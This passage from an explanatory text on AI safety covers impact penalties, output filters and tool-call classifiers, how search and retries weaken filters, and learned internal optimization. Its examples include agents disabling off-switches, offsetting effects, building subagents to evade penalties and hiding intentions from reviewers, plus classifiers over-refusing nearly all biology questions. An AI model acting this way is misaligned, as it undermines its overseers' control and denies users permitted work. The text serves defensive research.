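If the omitted attributes are held fixed, any gain in the proxy is a gain in total value. Stopping at the right moment would do slightly better here, but it would require knowing when to stop.

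The proof assumes that the proxy correctly values the attributes it mentions, so the proof covers omissions but not scoring errors, such as the robot arm's block that only looked as if it was in the slot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point out that an agent would have to avoid affecting a large and mostly unknown set of attributes. Practical penalties are meant to get around this by discouraging change in general. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which finds conditions for catastrophe in a related model, suggests a process limit instead and names quantilizers as a possible approach.

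### Choosing a baseline

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds where an agent moves from square to square.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it. Eating the sushi irreversibly changes the world from its starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. Agents with two of the three penalties tested did this, although it didn't help them reach their goal faster. An agent with no penalty mostly left the sushi alone, so the penalties caused the harm, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

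The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But another gridworld rewards the agent for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as impact. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. Similarly, an agent that earned its point for painting a car pink might then repaint the car its original colour.

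The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the intact vase is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to break it. However, it misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline too. To detect such effects, the agent has to simulate what would happen after each choice if it then did nothing, which requires a good model of the environment.

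Sometimes people want an agent to offset its effects. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over and break a vase. With the stepwise baseline and simulated futures, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. The inaction baseline would encourage it to close the door, but would also bring back the harmful kind of offsetting. One proposed remedy is to keep the inaction baseline and reward the agent for every moment the task remains done. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, because shutdown would end the rewards.

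Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but somebody has to define such a baseline separately for each task.

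Baselines can also help define how bad an outcome is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, count an agent as harmful if people end up with less than they would have had if nobody had deployed it. The harm is more catastrophic the further the outcome falls towards the value of a world unrelated to human preferences. Breaking a vase would rank very low on this scale, and undoing most of what people have built would rank near the top. The same idea explains why penalizing change is a reasonable default. People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to harm them than to help.

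### Relative reachability

Measuring impact by whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state gives any irreversible action the maximum penalty. After breaking one vase, the agent could therefore break a hundred more without increasing its penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues instead consider how many states the agent has put out of reach. They define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy, where N is the number of steps needed and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. With γ at 1, only the chance of ever getting there matters. The relative reachability penalty is

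$$d_{RR}(s;b)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}\max\big(R(b;y)-R(s;y),\,0\big),$$

the average loss of reachability over all possible states S.

In the gridworld for this measure, a box blocks the way to a goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and can later push it back. Strictly, both moves are irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box after pushing it back. A penalty based only on returning to the baseline therefore doesn't distinguish between the two paths, and it failed with all three baselines.

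Relative reachability penalises the push into the corner more than the push to the right. Suppose, for illustration, that the first makes 80% of states unreachable and the second only 5%. With a weight of 10, the penalties are 8 and 0.5. Each extra move loses one point, so the longer path is worth taking.

Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline did well in the sushi, vase and box gridworlds. But the researchers had tuned the weight separately for each penalty in each gridworld, using a measure of true performance that the agent never observed. The results therefore show which penalties can work with the right weight, but nobody has this measure to tune against outside a test environment. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, so a world with 1,000 states requires a million comparisons.

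### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward of type i that the agent could go on to collect after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The method, called attainable utility preservation, subtracts

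$$\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

from the ordinary reward. The denominator makes the penalty a proportion of what the agent could achieve by waiting.

Random goals help because damage tends to affect many goals at once. Spilling paint in a factory interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, probably including the one the designers intended. In the box gridworld, five random reward functions were enough.

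The penalty uses the absolute value of changes in the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, so it counts gains as well as losses. In one gridworld, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch, which it must do to reach its goal. Disabling the switch improves its prospects for nearly every auxiliary goal, because it can't achieve anything once it has shut down. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to this gain, but the absolute-value penalty for it is large.

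The penalty also depends on the timing of the comparison. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the off switch immediately is worth 250 points. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1, which is too small for such an important action. If the agent instead simulates continuing to do nothing, it compares 250 points with a shutdown, and the penalty is large. The method passed all five gridworld tests with these simulations, but the version without them disabled the switch.

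Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, but Turner and colleagues ran it with the inaction baseline and counted only losses. They expect it would pass with their design choices. However, penalizing gains also discourages an agent from making improvements that people would welcome.

These gridworlds had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules and a small disturbance can spread. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained agents in SafeLife to build or remove certain patterns. They measured side effects by how much the agents disturbed green cells that the reward ignored. They used a single auxiliary reward function, which came from a network trained on random exploration.

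| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |

The result was notable at the time because the penalty reduced side effects in such a large environment without anyone listing them, and in two cases the agent also earned a higher reward. On two of the tasks, however, a crude penalty for every changed cell prevented more side effects, although agents trained with it earned less reward. The researchers tested the agents mainly in the environments they had trained in, so the table provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

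### Calibrated Collective Oversight

The SafeLife agents needed an extra network to estimate what they could achieve, and nobody can write down all the states and rewards that a language-model agent might encounter. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) introduces Calibrated Collective Oversight, which keeps the structure of attainable utility preservation but replaces the estimates with scores from overseers. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple rule or anything else that assigns a number to an action.

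At each step, the main agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility score U. One of the options is always a cautious baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing or asking a person. If qᵢ is the score from overseer i, the penalty for action a is

$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i\left|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\right|,$$

and the program takes the action with the highest value of U − λΔ. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do. It is enough that some of them score a harmful action very differently from the baseline. The absolute value has an odd consequence, which is that an action that every overseer considers much better than the baseline also gets a large penalty.

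The program adjusts λ as it goes. After each step it observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 0 means that nothing bad happened, and sets

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha),$$

where α is the violation rate that the designer will tolerate and η is a step size. With α at 5% and η at 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a clean step lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 clean steps to cancel one violation, so λ holds steady when one step in 20 is a violation.

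Overman and Bayati proved that after n steps

$$\text{average loss}\;\leq\;\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{n},$$

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline action. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has picked. If λ̄ is 1 and λ₀ is 0, a target of 5% guarantees an average loss of at most 16% after 100 steps and 6.1% after 1,000.

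How large λ must be depends on the overseers. If no action beats the baseline by more than B points of utility, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ, then setting λ to B/κ is enough to exclude all harmful actions. With B at 10 and κ at 0.5, the threshold is 20, as in the ten-thousand-plan example. If the overseers barely distinguish a harmful action from the baseline, κ is small and λ must be very large.

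Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each responsible for one concern such as honesty or fairness. The baseline was whichever action had the fewest ethical violations. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

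| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, violations fell by about two fifths and the reward was no lower than without a penalty (the difference of 1.5 points is well within the variation between runs). The stricter target of 5% reduced the reward by more than a quarter.

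The program counted a violation only when a cleaner option was available, so the baseline's 0% rate is true by definition. Sonnet 4.5 also judged which actions were violations, so the experiment shows that the method can control the violations a judge detects. If a judge missed half of them, holding the detected rate at 5% would mean a true rate of 10%. Overman and Bayati show that delayed feedback and random errors matter less as a run gets longer, but if the judge consistently misses certain violations, that error doesn't average out.

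The guarantee also needs a baseline action that never causes a loss. An agent driving on a motorway may not have one.

The method isn't suited to very rare catastrophes, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. It learns from violations, and during a long stretch without any, it keeps lowering λ until one occurs. This is reasonable when the violations are white lies in a game, but not when they are catastrophes. The method would also be too slow, because with the values above, the second term of the bound would take about 11 million steps to fall to one in a million.

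### Effects that pass through a second agent

Attainable utility preservation limits what the agent itself can do, and an agent may be able to get around this limit by building another agent. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* works through the problem in a gridworld where a robot earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button. The robot's penalty depends on changes in how quickly it could get to a red button.

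With the stepwise baseline and no simulated futures, the penalty fails completely. The robot assembles a second robot, programs it to wait two turns and then act freely, and switches it on. None of these steps changes how quickly the first robot could reach the red button, so none incurs a penalty. The first robot then does nothing, which matches the baseline at every step, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the second robot does. Simulating future inaction partly fixes this. Because the first robot really will do nothing, the simulation includes what the second robot will actually do, and the second robot is never completely free. But if the simulation assumes that the first robot follows some other policy, the trick still works, because the first robot can program the second to behave well only while the first follows that policy.

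The inaction baseline still gives some protection. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the first robot would incur a penalty for taking it, because doing so would increase its power to press the red button. The second robot can take the short route without penalty, because the penalty concerns only the first robot's abilities. But it can't press the red button without penalty, since the first robot could then achieve that result just by waiting. The penalty therefore deters the second robot from pressing the red button, but not from gaining the ability to press it.

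Penalties for losing abilities are harder to undermine with a second agent. If the first robot gave away its own legs to build an independent helper, it would be penalized because it could no longer reach the red button. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, so with the inaction baseline a second agent undermines it less than it undermines attainable utility preservation.

Readers of the post disagreed about the remedy. One thought that robust measures would have to include specific facts about the environment, much as people use a child's age and many other details to decide who is responsible for a broken vase. Another replied that simple measures had already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was a distraction. SafeLife doesn't settle the disagreement, because none of its tasks gave the agent a helper to program. In Calibrated Collective Oversight, an overseer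 could object to launching a second agent, but only if it recognized what the second agent was for.

### When the impact measure is wrong

An impact measure is a proxy too, and the agent searches for ways to score well on it just as it does for the task. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for each kilogram of waste. Several reactions make the same product. The system picks one that produces little waste, but what it does produce is mostly toxic, while another reaction would have released a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Adjusting λ doesn't help, because a low weight leaves the toxic reaction in place and a high one shuts the plant down. (Whether a weaker search would be less likely to exploit such a flaw is a separate matter.)

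Measuring the right side effects requires some notion of which changes are bad, and the designers lacked that knowledge when they wrote the proxy. A value-neutral measure also discourages unplanned benefits. If the plant could remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, the measure would penalise the plant for doing so.

Most impact measures also require information about the state of the world. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that this confines them to simple settings such as gridworlds, because nobody can fully observe or even define the state of an open-ended environment. He proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement, since actions are easy to record. If experience shows that sequences of up to 99 actions carry very low risk, regulators might allow 100. This is closer to a step cap than to an impact penalty, and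 it assumes that one more action adds little risk.

Calibrated Collective Oversight avoids the problem differently, because its overseers judge a proposed action instead of measuring its effects. The quality of the penalty therefore depends on how well the overseers predict those effects.

### Paralysis and the choice of weight

Any useful action changes something, so a strict enough penalty makes doing nothing the best option. In the gridworlds used for attainable utility preservation, reaching the goal earns one point and ends the episode. Ending the episode leaves the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty is exactly λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes its task. In SafeLife, agents with a high λ stopped moving.

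There may be no weight that is both safe and useful. Suppose the agent in the ten-thousand-plan example can also do nothing, which has no impact and scores 3 points less than the harmless plans. As before, the disaster's measured impact is 0.5 higher than that of the harmless plans.

| Measured impact of the harmless plans | Agent causes the disaster | Agent picks a harmless plan | Agent does nothing |
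|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | λ below 20 | λ between 20 and 30 | λ above 30 |
| 0.2 | λ below 18.6 | Never | λ above 18.6 |

The usual advice on tuning, suggested by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, is to start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something effective. Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent may jump straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. This always happens in the second row, and even in the first row a designer who lowered λ in steps of 15 could miss the safe range.

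Side effects are harder to penalise in chaotic environments. A robot that crosses a room slightly alters the air, which could eventually change the weather and make the future very different from the one in which the robot stood still. Every action then has a large measured impact, and harmful actions no longer stand out. The problem gets worse as agents become more capable, because they can foresee more of these differences.

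One response is to describe the world more coarsely, for example by tracking total sales instead of each customer. Another is to compare probabilities instead of individual futures. The robot changes which days will be stormy but hardly changes how likely a storm is on any given day, so its measured impact would be small. Lindner and colleagues thought this second approach was promising in 2021 but knew of no method that had implemented it.

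They also suggest using the impact measure to trigger human review instead of as a penalty. If a planned action had a high measured impact, the agent would stop and ask its designer, who could approve useful changes and refuse harmful ones. The measure would then work more like an output filter, holding an action back before it takes effect.

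## Filtering outputs before they take effect

An output filter checks a system's outputs and blocks those it judges unsafe before they take effect. A high enough proxy score can outweigh an impact penalty, but it can't override a filter's yes-or-no decision, so a filter that made no errors would make even a full maximizer safe. Real filters make errors, and a system that searches harder is more likely to find an unsafe output that the filter wrongly allows.

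A filter may check text, a program or a tool call, which is an agent's request to run a command, send an email or use some other software. Most filters score how likely the input is to be harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold, the surrounding program may refuse, hand the request to another model, ask a person, or tell the agent to try something else. Some filters apply fixed rules instead, such as a ban on deleting databases.

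### Text classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its chatbot from giving detailed help with weapons of mass destruction. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution. They had a language model generate examples of both kinds and trained classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's request. Another checks the answer as the chatbot writes it, estimating after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The program cuts the answer off as soon as the estimate passes a set threshold.

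The researchers tested the filters on attempts to extract forbidden information, using only attempts they had kept out of the training data. The system refused 14% of these attempts without the filters and more than 95% with them. The filters also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor, which assesses each answer together with the request, since an answer can look harmless out of context. It works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the chatbot computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. Only exchanges that score as suspicious on the probe go to a larger classifier, and the program averages the two scores. A false alarm in the first stage therefore uses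 extra computation but doesn't annoy a user. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

The table compares four designs. A serious failure means that a method drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden test questions.

| Design | Computation, relative to the older design | Serious failures per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
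|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% as much computation as the chatbot itself. The evidence on protection is weaker, because the four designs' failure rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 failures. At the third design's rate, we would expect 1.7 failures in the 198,000 attempts on the final system, so finding one is weak evidence that the final system is better. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that is relative to the original paper's refusal rate of 0.38%, and the rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

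The average refusal rate can be low even when the rate in one field is high. Anthropic says it sets its thresholds with a safety margin, blocking some harmless requests near the boundary so that it misses fewer harmful ones, and it made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI then found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that starting with a very broad biology classifier let the company release the model while it worked on a more precise one. Anthropic often has its next-most-capable model answer a blocked request instead of refusing it, so false blocks do less harm and a wide margin is easier to justify.

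### Rules for tool calls

Fixed rules can filter tool calls more easily than text, because a program can check each call's name and arguments exactly. The classic rule in computer security is least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that AI agents typically have access to all their tools, whether or not the current task requires them.

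*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege to agents. For example, an agent asked to summarise a user's email and post the summary to the user's own chat account gets permission only to read recent emails and message that account. Progent blocks every tool call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules and proposes changes as the agent learns more about the task, and a mathematical solver checks whether each change would permit anything new. Tighter rules take effect automatically, while looser ones need approval. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which outsiders plant malicious instructions in an agent's data, Progent cut the outsiders' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%.

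Progent guarantees that permissions never widen without approval, even if something has misled the language model that writes the rules. It doesn't guarantee that every permitted call is harmless. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a formal checker to confirm that specified violations, such as private data reaching an unauthorized tool, can't occur with a given set of tools. The proof depends on someone labelling the data correctly and specifying the right violations.

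Other rules restrict actions that nobody can undo. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, sort tools into four types: those that only calculate, those that read data, those that make correctable changes and those that make permanent ones. An agent must propose a permanent change and wait for the user to confirm it. Sending an email counts as permanent because the sender can't reverse its effect once someone has read it. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models to follow such rules, but the training only partly carried over to unfamiliar tools, which is a reason to enforce the rules from outside the model.

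In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) automate the judgement about what an agent can undo. Before each call that would change something, their program looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it and rates each step from 0 to 1, using ratings that a person wrote in advance. The program blocks the call if the lowest rating is below 0.8. Across six models and three kinds of customer service, average task scores rose in 8 of 18 combinations. Scores often fell for stronger agents. Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks, presumably because many useful actions in a shop are hard to reverse. As Kang and colleagues say, these scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the blocking prevents.

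### Classifiers for tool calls

Fixed rules can't determine whether a user who asked to "clean up old branches" wanted the agent to delete the copies shared with colleagues. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier for such cases. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for approval. A quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a second stage reasons about the actions the first one flagged.

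| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false blocks but misses more dangerous actions. The test included only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

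Human reviewers may catch fewer dangerous commands than a classifier does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests caught only about 5%. They all worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful, but real users approve 97% of requests.

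OpenAI's equivalent is a separate agent that reviews a coding agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, a restricted area where it can work freely. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests and denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. They warn that the reviewer offers no firm guarantee, and that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed.

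### When harm is rare

How many of a filter's alarms are real depends on how common dangerous actions are, as well as on the filter's miss rate and false-block rate. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 (1 in 10,000) are dangerous. Anthropic's figures for real actions would then give the following results.

| | Both stages | First stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 83 | 93 |
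| Dangerous actions missed | 17 | 7 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 4,000 | 85,000 |
| Share of blocks that stop a danger | 2% | 0.1% |

Even the full filter raises about 48 false alarms for every real one, so a person who reviewed them all would soon start approving actions without checking them. Using the first stage alone would stop ten more dangerous actions but wrongly block 81,000 more safe ones. That could be worthwhile if the danger is a catastrophe, but not if it is a lost file.

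### How search weakens a filter

These rates describe the actions agents take in ordinary use. An optimizer picks its output from many candidates, so if harmful candidates score well, the filter has to catch all of them.

We can see this by changing the ten-thousand-plan example so that 100 of the plans are disastrous and all of them score higher than any harmless plan. The filter passes every harmless plan and has an independent 1% chance of missing each disastrous one. A system that proposes a random plan picks a disaster 1% of the time, and the filter misses 1% of those, so a disaster gets through once in 10,000 attempts. A maximizer that chooses among all the plans that pass will pick a disaster if the filter has missed even one. The probability of that is

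$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

| Chance of missing each disaster | Disaster with a random proposal | Disaster with a maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |

The filter still helps the maximizer's owner, because disaster would be certain without it. But a designer who measured the filter on random proposals would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 6,000. The result depends on the proxy ranking the disasters highest and on the system always taking the top plan, which a quantilizer behind the same filter wouldn't do.

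The 63% figure also depends on the filter's errors being independent. If all 100 disasters fall in the same blind spot, the filter has a 1% chance of missing all of them and otherwise catches them all, so the risk is 1%. With ten blind spots that each cover ten disasters, the risk is about 10%. Shared errors make a single search less dangerous, but if the blind spot exists, the filter will miss the same kind of disaster in every search.

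When a designer adds a second filter, any errors it shares with the first reduce its benefit. Two filters that each miss 1% of disasters, independently of each other, together miss 0.01%, which lowers the maximizer's risk from 63% to 1%. If both filters miss the same disasters, the second adds nothing. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of wrong answers to maths problems got past at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Filters that work in different ways may share fewer errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier gave better protection than combining the two classifiers.

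### Retrying after a block

When auto mode blocks an action, the program returns the reason to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way. In OpenAI's internal use, agents found an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials. False blocks are tolerable because the agent can retry, so each one delays the task a little instead of ending it.

But an agent that proposes one action after another until the filter accepts one is carrying out a search, with the filter as part of the selection rule. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a closely related procedure, which draws N proposals and picks at random among those that the checker accepts. If a proposal is good and accepted with probability a, and accepted at all with probability s, the chance of ending up with a good one is

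$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The formula gives the same answer for an agent that stops at the first accepted proposal. Suppose only 1 in 100 of an agent's proposals for a difficult task is safe, and the filter accepts every safe proposal and 1% of the unsafe ones. The chance that an unsafe proposal gets through is 1% with one attempt, 9% with up to ten and 43% with up to a hundred. It approaches 50% as the limit on attempts rises further, because accepted proposals are about as likely to be unsafe as safe. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that drawing more samples can't reduce a checker's probability of accepting a bad one. They found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once wrong answers carried a penalty.

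A cap on retries limits the agent's process to protect a limit on its outcomes. Auto mode stops the agent after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If an agent proposed only dangerous actions and the filter missed each with an independent probability of 17%, one would get through before the third block 43% of the time. With only the 20-block limit, one would get through 98% of the time. If the filter instead judged every version of an action the same way, retrying wouldn't help and the chance would stay at 17%. For real agents, the chance is probably in between, since a second attempt usually resembles the first.

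*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, argues that when designers forbid a plan, the next-best plan is often a close variant that has the same fault but avoids the wording of the ban. This happens only when the system is still searching for the same thing and the domain is too complicated for anyone to list all the variants. A designer who forbids the centre square in noughts and crosses can be sure that no other square is equivalent, but nobody can list every way of misusing a bank account. The entry therefore recommends listing what a system may do instead of what it may not, as Progent does. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers having the AI learn the intention behind each ban, but safety then depends on the AI having learned it correctly.

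### Limits in principle

A filter assesses an output before it takes effect, so it has to predict the consequences. This is easy for a command that deletes a database and hard for a business plan whose effects depend on how competitors respond. For some actions, carrying them out may be the only way to find out how harmful they are.

Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. An agent that tidies a company's storage might delete redundant backups one at a time. Each deletion is reasonable while other copies exist, and a filter that assesses each one separately could approve them until the last copy is gone. A filter that keeps a record of earlier actions can catch this within one session, but not if the deletions are spread over several agents with separate records.

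Two theoretical results limit what any filter can guarantee. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proves that a filter on meaning must either allow everything or block everything if the model can follow arbitrary instructions about the form of its output and the filter has no information about how the reader will interpret it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if a certain kind of slow-to-solve cryptographic puzzle exists, then for every language model there is a second model whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. These worst-case results rule out a filter that works for every model and every reader, but they don't show how often a particular filter will fail in ordinary use.

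## How search comes to happen inside a trained network

In best-of-n, the surrounding program does the searching, and engineers can count the candidates it compares. A trained network can also compare plans within its own activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Nobody programs this internal search. It can arise because training favours whatever scores well, and searching improves scores on some tasks. The evidence for it is strong in small networks that play a puzzle game, partial in a chess network and more limited in language models.

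### The training process and the network it produces

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The usual training procedure is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights, and the paper calls it the base optimizer. If the network it finds also searches, for instance through possible moves in a game, that network is an optimizer too, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer.

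The training process and the trained network can optimize for different objectives. Engineers choose the score used in training, but the network's objective is whatever happened to work during training. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that looks for red things would plan an efficient route to the furniture.

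Whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works inside, not on how good its results are. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but the person who designed it did the searching. Most image classifiers are similar, since training has tuned them to label pictures accurately and they don't search when they label one.

A simple model shows when training would favour a network that searches. Suppose the training process can supply P bits of optimization, in Yudkowsky's units, and the network will face N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Producing a network that can contribute x bits of search in any situation uses up f(x) of the training bits, and the rest are spread over the N situations. The total for each situation is then

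$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

Suppose a network is trained on N kinds of situation, and each bit of internal search takes 50 bits of training. An extra bit of search then removes 50/N bits of tuning from each kind of situation and adds one bit back, so search is worth learning when N is more than 50. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and the threshold shouldn't be taken literally because real situations overlap. But the model gives a reason to expect internal search in systems with very varied training.

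Training tends to favour simple solutions, which can encourage search because "search for a way out" is a much shorter description than a list of every turn in a long maze. Memory also makes search easier because the network can store intermediate results. A penalty on running time should discourage internal search, since it favours networks that learn good rules of thumb during training. Hubinger and colleagues offered these as hypotheses before anyone had found a clear example of a network that had learned to search.

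### Searching and having searched

A network that doesn't search can still give outputs as strong as one that does if its weights store the results of earlier searches. For example, two delivery robots might both take the shortest route through a building. One compares routes every morning, while the other follows the shortest route it learned from a planning program. They behave identically until somebody locks a door along the way. Then the first robot finds another route and the second gets stuck.

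Stored results can be just as harmful as a live search. In the ten-thousand-plan example, a network trained to copy a maximizer's choice would output the disastrous plan every time, without comparing any plans. Most networks probably fall between the two robots, because they learn general rules of thumb that work in many unfamiliar situations.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, is the classic example of moving search into weights. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the program started with a network that knew only the rules and played against itself. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then runs 1,600 simulations of possible continuations, favoring moves that the network rates highly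 or that the search has rarely tried. The program chooses a move based on how often the search visited it.

After the game, training adjusts the network to predict what the search chose and who won. If the search gave move a the probability πₐ and the network gave it pₐ, and if the network estimated the result as v when it was really z (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), then training reduces

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\ln p_a,$$

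plus a small term that discourages large weights. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search likes it and gives it 60%. Training pushes the network's 10% towards 60%, so next time the network will suggest the move before any search takes place. The next search starts from these better suggestions and finds still better moves, which become the next targets.

The largest version trained for about 40 days on 29 million games. Its network alone, always playing its most probable move, reached a rating of 3,055 Elo, compared with 5,185 with tree search. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network alone was only 89 points behind AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that had beaten the European champion using search on 176 graphics processors.

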